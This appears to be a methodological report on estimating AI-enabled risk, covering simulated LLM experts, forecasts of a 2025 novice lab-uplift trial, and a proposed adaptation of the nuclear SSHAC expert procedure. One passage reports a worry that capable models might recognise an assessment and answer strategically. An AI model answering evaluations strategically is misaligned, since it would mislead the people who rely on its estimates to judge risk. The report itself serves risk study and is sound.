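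Narrow ranges can also distort the result. In two of SaferAI's nine risk models, the estimated risk with the AI of the time was lower than the risk without AI. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. Another was that they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which cut off its long tail of high values and lowered the average.

Simulated experts may be most useful for testing questions before human experts see them. The ransomware study's worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the amount when a victim pays, and the human experts read it that way. Four of the five simulated experts on each model instead started from the average over all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. On Claude Opus 4.1, feedback led the one simulated expert that had read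 the question correctly to lower its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, closer to the others. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every first-round answer at the lowest capability level came within 6% of $550,000. A rehearsal like this costs a few dollars and could help avoid losing experts' answers to a misreading, as happened in the pilot by Murray and colleagues.

### Asking AI about AI risk

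Jackson and colleagues object that using language models to estimate the risk from language models is circular. They worry that more capable models may recognise when they are part of an assessment and answer strategically. They also expect policymakers to trust such estimates less than those of human experts, even if both are equally accurate.

Disagreement with human experts isn't in itself a sign of such bias, because models can also differ widely from experts on subjects that give them no obvious reason to be biased. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

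A more immediate problem is that the models were trained on much of the same literature that the experts have read. Lorenz and Fritz used cybersecurity studies published after GPT-5.1's and Claude Opus 4.1's training data ended, so the answers were not in the training data, but the arguments and assumptions behind them could have been. Agreement between a simulated panel and a human one therefore supports an estimate less strongly than agreement between two independent human panels would.

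Simulated experts would also fail the screening question about recent AI. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so on its own it lacks information about the models an attacker would use now. Organisers have to supply that information, and the estimates depend heavily on it. When Lorenz and Fritz had the two models predict how often various AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, the predictions' correlation with the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation was negative on two of the three.

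Success on benchmarks is also easier to predict than a cross-domain node, because the models can compare each agent with similar ones. The 2025 laboratory trial would be a harder test. Both models' training data ended before the trial began, so researchers could give them its design, ask them to predict the success rates with and without language models, and compare their answers with those of the 77 people who made the same forecast.

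## Domain experts or generalist forecasters

The 77 people who forecast the 2025 laboratory trial were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which allows a rare comparison of domain experts and generalists on the same cross-domain node. Before anyone knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked them what share of the novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks. The superforecasters were the most accurate, and the virologists, who know the laboratory work best, were the least accurate.

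### What each group predicted

The table gives the median forecasts, along with the rates that the trial's designers assumed when they chose the number of participants.

| | Web alone | With models | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
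| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group's median was higher with models than without, but the trial found no such difference.

Parry and colleagues tested the differences between the groups and found none that reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the differences are less certain than they appear in the table. The clearest was in the forecasts for the model group, where virologists gave a median of 40% and everyone else 20% (p = 0.065). If virologists were no different from the others, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. The same comparison for the web group gave p = 0.179. Comparing superforecasters with all the domain experts gave p = 0.239 for the model group and p = 0.727 for the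 web group, even though the web medians were 8% and 20%. These tests compare averages, so a few extreme answers can hide a difference that is plain in the medians.

Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the original forecasters and recalculates the medians. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists had the highest. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems too strong because the order may not have held in nearly a quarter of the samples.

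Superforecasters made up ten of the 15 most accurate respondents, which is somewhat better evidence. Parry and colleagues scored each respondent on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and precision. If a person's group made no difference, superforecasters would have taken ten or more of the top 15 places less than 2% of the time. That figure is a little too low, because Parry and colleagues tried several cut-offs before settling on the top 15.

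However, all of this concerns a single trial. A forecaster who gives low numbers for everything would have looked skilful in 2025, but would do badly if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 30% and 40%.

### An error about novices and an error about models

A forecast for the model group combines beliefs about how many novices would succeed with the web alone and how much models would multiply that number. The next table shows each median forecast divided by the actual result, so 1 means no error. The third column is the product of the first two.

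| | Web-only success | Effect of models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Virologists | 4.6 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| All 77 forecasters | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The virologists mostly misjudged novices, while the superforecasters mostly misjudged models. Five of the 76 people in the web-only group succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly be about 3% to 14%, which is consistent with the superforecasters' estimate of 8%. In the model group, four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' estimate of 16% for that group was therefore too high, even after allowing for chance.

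It is less clear that the virologists misjudged the models. Their medians imply that models multiply success by 1.33, almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all five tasks together. The superforecasters' 2.0 is also inside the interval for that estimate, though further from the middle. The virologists' multiplier may be lower partly because they started from 30%, which leaves less room to multiply. But they also expected a smaller effect on the odds, which have no such limit (a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the superforecasters). In percentage points, however, the virologists expected the larger gain, ten points compared with eight, and both exceed the 6.9 points at the top of the trial's interval.

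These comparisons use group medians, so one virologist might have expected models to have no effect and another a large one. Still, the medians suggest that organisers should always ask for the success rate without AI as well as with it. A virologist who gives only the 40% figure might expect models to help a lot or might expect beginners to do well without them, and these views call for different corrections.

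The tendency to overestimate the effect of models may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. Researchers usually test a treatment because they think it might work, and forecasters hear their reasons. In this case, forecasters could also have known that language models were outscoring virologists on written tests. A large effect was a natural guess, and it would have been correct for written work, since the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were about four times as accurate with models.

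### Why the virologists expected so much of beginners

In psychology, the curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. In a 1990 experiment described in The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge*, people tapped out popular songs with their fingers while hearing the tunes in their heads, and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them. The listeners, who heard only the taps, recognised 2.5% of 120 melodies.

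Learning can cause the same problem within an hour. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, had 131 students answer 40 trivia questions, read the correct answers, and estimate what percentage of other students would know each one without studying. The students went through the same questions three times. By the third round, their estimates were worse on average, and they were worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder conclude that learning removes a useful clue, because once someone knows all the answers, a question that used to be hard no longer feels harder than the rest. Relying too much on one's own knowledge doesn't seem to explain the result, since reducing that reliance didn't improve the estimates.

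Both changes were small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and knowing a fact is different from being able to culture cells. But a virologist has had years of practice rather than three rounds, and experts made a similar pair of errors in the trial, misjudging both how many beginners would get through and which tasks would stop them. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilots, but still found that the tasks as a whole were much harder for novices than they had expected, particularly cloning and virus production, while cell culture was much easier than expected.

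Experts also seem to underestimate how long beginners take. The training company OpenSesame recounts an experiment by Pamela Hinds in which people predicted how long a first-time user would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone. The more expert the predictor, the more they underestimated the time. On a question with a deadline, a virologist might be right that a third of novices could eventually finish the core tasks but far wrong about how many could do it in eight weeks.

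Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give two reasons why experience doesn't correct such errors. First, as a skill becomes automatic, experts lose track of the separate steps and find it hard to describe what they do. Second, experience improves judgement only when it comes with prompt and accurate feedback. Virologists get that feedback about their own experiments and the students they supervise, but rarely about an untrained person working alone for two months.

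Medical examiners make a very similar estimate when they set pass marks by the Angoff method. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains that each examiner judges the probability that a student on the borderline of passing would answer a question correctly. Examiners who find this difficult imagine a hundred such students instead. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, about an examination for British physicians, cites studies suggesting that examiners' judgements of difficulty are close to random when they have no data on how candidates performed. When they have this data, they may follow the data and stop using their own knowledge of the subject. *Insights into the Angoff method* is more favourable, concluding from simulated data that the method is valid with about 15 judges and a long enough test. But it advises including judges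 with different levels of expertise, because experts may expect more of candidates than non-experts do.

Inexperience with probabilities could also have contributed. A person who is unsure and not used to giving percentages may drift towards the middle of the scale, which would raise the forecast when the true answer is 6.6%. People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen, which could have raised the forecasts further. A virologist who thought that two novices in three would manage each of the three tasks, and who multiplied correctly, would say 0.67³, or 30%. One who thought that half would manage each task should have said 12.5%, but could easily have said 30% without doing the multiplication. Organisers can detect this error by also asking for a forecast for each task and checking whether these are consistent with the forecast for the whole sequence.

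This explanation accounts less well for the difference between the two kinds of domain expert, because biosecurity experts are not professional forecasters either, yet their medians were lower than the virologists'. It may matter more whether a person starts with the details of the case (the inside view) or with how often similar cases succeed (the outside view). *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports that researchers more familiar with a study were more overconfident about whether it would replicate, and that experts in general did no better than trainees. One possible reason is that experts concentrate on the inside view when the outside view would serve them better. Asked about the laboratory trial, a virologist may go through the procedure and see nothing that an intelligent student couldn't do. A superforecaster is more likely to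 ask how often unsupervised beginners finish any difficult project in eight weeks. Still, the most-cited researchers in the cancer study seemed to forecast somewhat better, which is a reason not to dismiss experts.

Of these explanations, the curse of knowledge fits the forecasts best, because most of the virologists' error was in their estimates of the rate without models. But only 17 virologists took part, and nobody has tested the explanation on them directly.

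### How the result changed the risk estimates

The survey also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the trial's results, showed them one another's forecasts and asked again. Sixty-five of the 77 replied. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

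The respondents' answers were also much closer together in the second survey than in the first, when the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Since the respondents learned the result and saw the other forecasts at the same time, it isn't possible to tell which of the two brought them closer. If it was mainly the other forecasts, their agreement is little evidence of accuracy.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the model group succeeded. It was 0.7% if 25% succeeded and the web group stayed at 5%, a fivefold uplift, and 1.3% if half of the model group succeeded. These medians lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success. On this line, about two thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate would remain even if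 no novice could do the work. This is reasonable, because accidents and trained attackers could also cause an outbreak. Because of this remaining risk, a fivefold rise in success only slightly more than doubles the total.

The same line suggests that the trial should have lowered risk estimates more than it did. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27% of the model group to succeed, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.7% on the line, compared with 0.3% for a success rate of 5%. On that basis, the estimate should have fallen by more than half, but it fell by a third. Some respondents may have expected models to improve enough by 2028 to make up for the low success rate. Others may not have connected their forecast of the trial with their forecast of an outbreak. Respondents did cut their estimates of the chance that novices could make a live virus far more than their estimates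 of outbreak risk, so they accepted the result as evidence about the laboratory node.

The forecasters may have relied too heavily on the known result when predicting a 2026 repeat of the same size. The middle half of their forecasts for the model group ran from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 people in the group, only five successes would give a result in that range. Almost everybody had evidently started from the known result, including people who had disagreed widely a few months before.

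### The 2022 tournament

The laboratory trial is one event, so a larger set of forecasts is a useful comparison. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the domain experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, neither group substantially changed the other's view. The laboratory trial seems to have narrowed disagreement more than those months of discussion did, although the two surveys asked about different risks over different periods.

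When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows cover scores on tests of mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
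|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability. These four questions are not independent tests, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all of them.

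On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

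In all of these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This made them more accurate about carbon capture and hydrogen, where little changed, but less accurate about AI tests, where a great deal did. The same tendency may explain their success with the laboratory trial, since models made little difference to novices in 2025. If later models can coach beginners well, this tendency will make superforecasters slow to predict it.

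In the tournament, domain experts did no worse than superforecasters across the 38 questions. They should have done worse if inexperience with probabilities were a serious handicap, so inexperience is also a less likely explanation for the virologists' forecasts.

Forecasters have thus underestimated how quickly AI models would reach a given test score, as the 2025 biorisk survey also found, and overestimated what novices would do with models that had reached it. These errors can cancel in a risk model that multiplies the probability of a capability level by the share of novices who would succeed at that level. Suppose the true values are 60% and 10%. A panel that estimates 30% and 20% gets the right product, 6%, by luck. Once a model reaches that level, the first value becomes 100%, and the panel's estimate of the product is 20% when it should be 10%.

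### Which group should estimate which part

The tournament results favour machine learning specialists over superforecasters for estimating the probability of each capability level. But the specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to outcomes that occurred, which is still poor, so their forecasts need checking against a simple extension of the trend in test scores.

A measured rate is the best source for the share of novices who succeed without AI. Where none exists, superforecasters who have seen results from comparable groups of novices are probably a better choice than virologists, who should not be the only source. Virologists' knowledge is still valuable because they can explain which tasks are comparable and what usually goes wrong in them, without having to give a percentage.

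No group has shown that it can estimate the effect of models on novices. The virologists' ratio was the closest, and it would have been more useful with a more accurate baseline. Multiplying their 1.33 by the measured web-only rate of 6.6% gives 8.8% for the model group, much closer to the actual 5.2% than any group's own forecast. This calculation relies on hindsight, and the medians of 17 people may have produced a ratio this close by accident. Still, it suggests giving domain experts a measured baseline and asking only how far AI would change it. The experience with medical examinations suggests that experts who see such data may just repeat them, which is another reason to ask for their own baseline first.

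Accuracy on short-term questions is little help in deciding whose estimate of the final risk to believe. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and the survey on the laboratory trial showed no clear link either. Domain experts and generalist forecasters sometimes agree, as they did in the reviews of Righetti's epidemic model. When they differ, a modeller should report each group's estimates of the final risk separately, along with its assumptions about novices and models.

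## Separating those who inform from those who judge: the nuclear seismic model

The virologists' forecasts of the 2025 laboratory trial were the least accurate, so organisers need a way to use what specialists know without depending on the numbers they give. Nuclear regulators do this for earthquakes, using a procedure that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) devised in the 1990s after two large American studies of the 1980s reached very different results. Under SSHAC rules, some specialists only supply evidence, others only argue for a view, and a small team hears them all and sets the probabilities.

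The committee wrote mainly about obtaining and combining expert opinion and much less about calculating the hazard, as reviewers noted in the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*. This focus makes the procedure easier to borrow for other subjects. The version described here is from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked every operating American nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and all of them now have a study that follows the procedure.

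### Centre, body and range

Earthquake hazard is the yearly frequency with which shaking at a site exceeds a given strength. Nuclear plant designers usually need to know about shaking with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Instrument records are far too short to show this directly, and specialists disagree about how large a fault's earthquakes can be and how strongly the ground will shake.

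A SSHAC team represents the disagreement with a logic tree. The tree has a branching point for each disputed quantity and a branch for each answer the team considers defensible. The team gives every branch a weight, and the weights at each branching point sum to 1. An analyst then calculates the hazard for every path through the tree. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

The aim is to capture what the NRC calls the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. The invented tree below applies this to the laboratory node. It branches on the share of novices who would complete the trial's core tasks using only the web, and on the factor by which today's best models would multiply that share. Weights are in brackets.

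| Success with the web alone | Models add nothing: ×1 (0.3) | Models correct bad plans: ×2 (0.5) | Models also coach at the bench: ×4 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (0.25) | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 7% (0.50) | 7% | 14% | 28% |
| 12% (0.25) | 12% | 24% | 48% |

The median is 14% and the average is 15.8%. Just over three quarters of the weight lies between 7% and 24%, and the full range is 4% to 48%.

The NRC tells the team to leave out interpretations the team finds indefensible, rather than give them a small weight for the sake of inclusiveness. If the team in the example gave even 5% weight to a claim that 90% of novices would succeed, just to avoid an argument, the average would rise from 15.8% to 19.5%.

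The opposite mistake is a distribution that is too narrow. People tend to underestimate their uncertainty, and a team that considers only published models may miss possibilities that nobody has published. The team can therefore build its own models.

According to the NRC, organisers of ordinary elicitations assume that experts arrive with the answers and need only be asked the right questions. A SSHAC study instead gives the people who set the weights a long time to learn from others. This suits a cross-domain node, because hardly anyone starts out knowing both fields.

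### Who does what

| Role | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data impartially, including gaps, assumptions and uncertainties | Does not interpret the data as an input to the hazard calculation |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular model, method or value and defends it against challenge | Takes no part in weighting the alternatives |
| Technical integration team | Evaluates the evidence, builds and weights the logic tree, and owns the result | May not favour any view, including its members' own earlier work |
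| Participatory peer review panel | Checks throughout the study that the team follows the procedure and justifies its decisions | Does not decide whether it agrees with the model |

Owning the result means that every member of the integration team must understand the whole model and stand behind it, including the parts that colleagues built. The leader has to remove a member who keeps taking sides.

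Data and interpretation can be hard to separate. In the NRC's example, geologists may present underground images made with sound waves either with or without their own reading of where the faults are. If resource experts start arguing for an interpretation at the first workshop, the team's leader should steer them back to the data, because the second workshop is for debate.

One person can hold several roles at different times. A resource expert, or even a member of the integration team, may act as a proponent at a designated point in the study. Everyone present must know that the role has changed, and a team member must return to judging impartially afterwards. The NRC reports that this has worked well. Some team members who presented their own models openly described the models' weaknesses, and a few proposed that the team not use their models.

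The review panel begins work at the planning stage, because a serious omission found at the end could force the team to repeat almost the whole study. Its members don't represent their employers. When the study ends, they write a closure letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical decisions.

### A Level 3 study from start to finish

SSHAC studies come in four levels of increasing size. A Level 3 study typically has an integration team of at least five people for each main part of the model and a review panel of four to seven. The organisers first write a plan and start a shared database, so that the whole team works from the same evidence. They then hold at least three workshops.

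The first workshop covers the important issues and the available data. Analysts may run rough calculations beforehand to see which uncertainties affect the hazard most. They present only relative results, because people who have seen an early hazard figure may keep their own estimates close to it. Resource experts then describe their data, and the integration team questions them. Regulators, the review panel and other observers normally comment only at the end of the day. The team leaves with a list of the issues that matter and the data that could settle them, and it may commission new measurements.

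At the second workshop, proponents of rival models present their cases, if possible one directly after another on the same question. The team asks each proponent about the model's weaknesses and its support among other specialists. If a proponent can't attend, the team's leader should present that person's view. The leader also helps poor speakers, so that the team doesn't judge a model by its proponent's speaking skill.

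Most of the judging happens outside the workshops, in closed meetings of three to five days where the team builds a preliminary logic tree. One or two members of the review panel can watch. The NRC advises the team not to write up the preliminary tree in detail, because people who have put a lot of work into a draft become reluctant to change it.

At the third workshop, the team presents its preliminary tree for feedback, and the analysts now show actual hazard figures and which branches influence them most. The review panel, until then an observer, questions the team directly. The team then holds at least one more working meeting, completes the model and explains it to the panel before writing the report.

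The panel comments in writing after every workshop, and the team's leader replies in writing. The final report has to list all the data the team considered, including data it didn't use, and justify every weight and every excluded model. An outside reviewer should be able to reproduce the calculation from the report.

At Level 2, a small team consults outside experts individually and asks them to confirm in writing that it has recorded their views correctly. Workshops are optional. NRC staff took part in a Level 2 study, published in 2021, of how the ground at a site alters the shaking. At Level 4, each expert or small group builds a separate logic tree, and a facilitator combines them, usually with equal weights. The combined tree can become enormous. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study for Swiss nuclear plants, ended with 10²⁶ possible paths. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring, and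 Level 3 has become the usual choice for American nuclear plants.

### A proposal for the laboratory node

The NRC wrote its guidelines for earthquakes. It considers the method suitable for other natural hazards, but found too little experience applying it to them to write detailed instructions. AI is even further from the method's original use, so what follows is a proposal. The question is what share of novices would complete the 2025 trial's three core tasks in the same eight weeks with the best models now available.

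The resource experts would be people who ran the trial, people who test language models on biology problems, and instructors who keep records of where laboratory students fail. The trial's staff would report its success rates, conditions and missing data, but would not estimate how many novices would succeed with a newer model.

Each column of the invented tree would need a proponent. One would argue that written advice can't teach laboratory skill, so models still add nothing. Another would argue that bad plans stopped most participants in the cloning task, and that newer models plan better. A third would argue that models can now coach a beginner through failures at the bench. A superforecaster could also use the outside view to argue that the success rate without models is low.

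The integration team might have six members:

- a machine learning researcher who measures what models can do;
- a virologist who trains beginners;
- a statistician;
- a superforecaster;
- two people who have watched novices use models for practical work.

The virologist would explain to the others what goes wrong in laboratory work but would be only one of six people setting the weights. The review panel would need specialists in laboratory biology, machine learning and expert judgement, preferably people with no connection to the trial.

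Some people would probably need more than one role. Righetti, for example, could present the trial's results as a resource expert, then say he is changing roles and defend the estimate from his epidemic model as a proponent. If he also joined the integration team, he would have to judge his own estimate as critically as anyone else's.

| Workshop | Who speaks | Agenda | What the organisers record |
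|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Issues and data | Trial staff, model testers, laboratory instructors | Which uncertainties affect the answer most; what the trial measured; how current models handle the same problems | The important issues, the shared database and the gaps in it |
| 2. Rival explanations | The proponents | Why so few novices succeeded; what each view predicts for a new trial; challenges from the team and from other proponents | Each argument, the number it implies and the result that would count against it |
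| 3. Feedback | The integration team, with the review panel asking questions | The draft tree, the reasons for its weights, and the branches that matter most | The panel's comments and the team's replies |

Between the first two workshops, the team could commission a cheap new measurement. The model testers could take the questions participants asked about cloning from the trial's chat transcripts and put them to a current model. Biologists who don't know which model wrote each answer would then count the workable plans. This would test the second proponent's claim about planning, though it wouldn't show whether a novice would follow the plan.

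In the third workshop, the analyst would show how the average changes when the team fixes one quantity at a time. In the invented tree, fixing the effect of models at ×1 gives an average of 7.5%, and fixing it at ×4 gives 30%. Fixing success with the web alone at 4% gives 8.4%, and fixing it at 12% gives 25.2%. The effect of models changes the average more, so the team would spend slightly more of its remaining time on it.

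### Cost and the small team

Three workshops and four working meetings, each lasting up to five days, can take 35 days of an integrator's time, not counting reading and writing. The project manager has to work at least half-time. The NRC justifies this effort by arguing that a Level 3 result is likely to stay valid for longer and face fewer challenges from regulators. This is a good argument for a nuclear plant but a weaker one for AI, where a result may not stay valid for long however carefully a team prepares it.

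A full study therefore makes sense only for a node that strongly affects the final risk and appears in several risk models. For other nodes, a Level 2 study with one added workshop would be more realistic. The best one to add is probably the full study's second workshop, because proponents can answer one another there, which they can't do in separate telephone calls.

The result also depends heavily on the few people who set the weights. Before the 2025 trial, a team made up mostly of virologists could have collected every relevant paper, heard every proponent, and still predicted that about 30% of novices would succeed with the web alone. The review panel might not have objected, because the NRC asks it to check the reasons for the weights rather than judge the weights in detail, and a wrong number can have plausible reasons.

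The main safeguards are a mixed team, public reasons for each weight, and proponents who challenge the team's assumptions. A Level 4 study would also show how much the integrators disagree, since each builds a separate tree. A cheaper way to get some of this information is to have every member of a Level 3 team privately write down weights before the team agrees on a common set. The private weights should be published too, because readers should know if two members would have given 5% and 30% for the same quantity.

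### Judgement without a score

The procedure's strongest critic was Klügel, who worked at one of the Swiss plants. In *Expert Judgement Methods* (2005), he wrote that PEGASOS had failed to give results that decision-makers could use. He complained that its probability curves were so flat that they barely favoured one answer over another. He argued that experts' probabilities must be checkable against observation, and that the SSHAC rules lacked a specialist in probability who could turn the other experts' beliefs into consistent numbers.

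Klügel's employer had an interest in lower hazard estimates. A flat curve also isn't necessarily a mistake, since specialists who know little should give a wide distribution. His criticism concerned a Level 4 study and came 13 years before the current guidelines, but his demand for checks against observation applies to every level. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the centre, body and range, and says that such a test would make the study unnecessary.

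This reply is only partly convincing. Nobody can check the final hazard figure directly, but organisers could test the team's judgement on related questions with known answers, such as how strongly the ground shook at certain sites in a recent earthquake. Instead, the NRC relies largely on warning experts about overconfidence and other common errors, and on having colleagues challenge them. Scored predictions would show experts how overconfident they are, which a warning doesn't do.

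Ordinary experience can't provide the missing test. If shaking of a certain strength has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, a plant that operates for 40 years has only a 0.4% chance of experiencing it. *Objective Validation of Seismic Hazard Source Models* (Musson, 2004) observed that seismologists had no established procedure for checking whether a hazard model resembled reality. *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Rood et al., 2020) still described the lack of an accepted method as a fundamental problem.

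Their own solution uses boulders in California that balance on a narrow base. A boulder that has stood for thousands of years shows that no earthquake in that time shook the ground hard enough to topple it. *Earthquake hazard assessment evaluated by fragile geologic features in coastal Central California* (Caklais, Rood and colleagues, 2018) describes rejecting the branches of a logic tree that are inconsistent with the surviving boulders. This lowered the average hazard estimate by 27%, according to Temblor's *Ready to roll rocks improve seismic hazard models*, and reduced the uncertainty by up to 49%, according to the American Geophysical Union's *Precariously balanced rocks inform earthquake risk*.

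So the original model probably overestimated the hazard, but that doesn't mean SSHAC studies generally do. Measuring the procedure's own effect would require running the same test on several models, some from SSHAC studies and some from simpler methods. The rocks do show that an observation can rule out branches that specialists had considered defensible.

Researchers could score the judgement in an AI study much sooner. If they repeated the laboratory trial every six months, as METR proposes, the integration team and the proponents could publish forecasts before each result. Comparing the forecasts with the results would show whether the team's weighting was more accurate than the individual views it had weighed. A few trials would not be enough to rank the people involved, but they could expose a large error like the one the virologists made in 2025. The organisers could also include shorter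 tests, such as asking the team how often a new model will correct a faulty cloning plan and checking the answer within days.

### Keeping the result current

Evidence about earthquakes usually changes slowly. The NRC notes that the US Department of Energy requires its nuclear sites to review their natural hazard assessments at least every ten years. But evidence about AI models can go out of date within months, so a team that spent a year on the laboratory node could produce a careful estimate for models that few people still use.

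The rules for updating an earthquake study offer a partial solution. A small team first does a Level 1 study, which is mostly a literature review, and compares it with the existing study to check whether the data, the inputs, the results or the reasons behind them have changed. If only one part is out of date, a Level 2 or 3 study can revise just that part.

As in sequential conditioning, the team can update the effect of models in the invented tree without changing the estimate of success with the web alone. If a new model leads the team to change the weights for ×1, ×2 and ×4 from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the average rises from 15.8% to 20.3%. Two or three members of the original team and two reviewers from the panel could stay available for such revisions. They could agree in advance what would prompt one, such as a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of saved cloning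 questions to which a new model gives workable answers.

Some advances would make the tree obsolete. If an AI model could operate laboratory equipment, the team would have to ask how much of the work a novice still does by hand. Neither branching point covers that question, so the team would need new proponents and a new tree.

Evidence is also harder to access in an AI study. The integration team in an earthquake study can usually read everything it needs, and the NRC encourages organisers to let outsiders watch the workshops. AI companies keep some test results for unreleased models private, and biosecurity researchers withhold details that could help an attacker. An AI study could publish its tree, weights and general reasons, and let only the team and the review panel see the restricted evidence. Outside readers could then repeat the arithmetic, but they would have to trust the panel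 on whether the evidence supports the weights.

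## How briefers influence a panel, and how to check it

Outside specialists in a SSHAC study don't set the probabilities, but they can influence the people who do. So can briefers, the outsiders who inform other kinds of panel. Biologists estimating how novices would do with a new AI model have to learn about the model from someone, usually a person who builds, sells or tests it, or campaigns about it. Organisers can't make that person neutral, but they can record what the panel believed before and after the briefing and work out how much of the change the briefing caused.

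### What changes an estimate

A briefing should change estimates when it supplies facts the panel lacked. For example, biologists who hadn't heard that newer models avoid several of the planning mistakes from the 2025 cloning task would have good reason to raise their estimates.

Estimates can also change for worse reasons. A number can anchor later answers, even if the speaker offers it only as an example. The 25% baseline in the Cybench pilot carried the same risk. A live demonstration shows one success that the briefer chose, and the panel may remember it better than a failure rate on a slide. A weak claim can sound strong because the briefer works for a famous employer. A briefer can also mislead by leaving something out, such as how many questions a model got wrong on a test where it outscored the experts.

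Organisers can ask each panellist to write a sentence explaining any change in their estimate. Others can examine a reason such as "The model asks for a photograph when the description is vague", whereas "The speaker seemed confident" is a warning sign that the briefer's manner may have influenced the estimate.

### Experiments on taking advice

Psychologists study advice with a simple design called the judge–advisor system. A participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and answers again. The weight of advice is

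(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

so 0 means that the participant ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it. If both people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is usually about 0.5.

People typically give advice less weight than their own opinions. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found this when they had students estimate the dates of 15 historical events, with a small bonus for accuracy. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the research and put the usual weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and got an average of 0.39.

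In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students answered the same kind of questions and gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, when the best weight would have averaged 0.44. The advice still cut their average error from 56 years to 45. The best weight would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. The weights varied widely, from 0.3 or less in 58% of answers to 0.7 or more in 22%. A panel's average may likewise shift because a few members adopted the briefer's view outright.

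Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, a briefer who explains their reasoning should have more influence than the advisers in most of these experiments, who gave only numbers.

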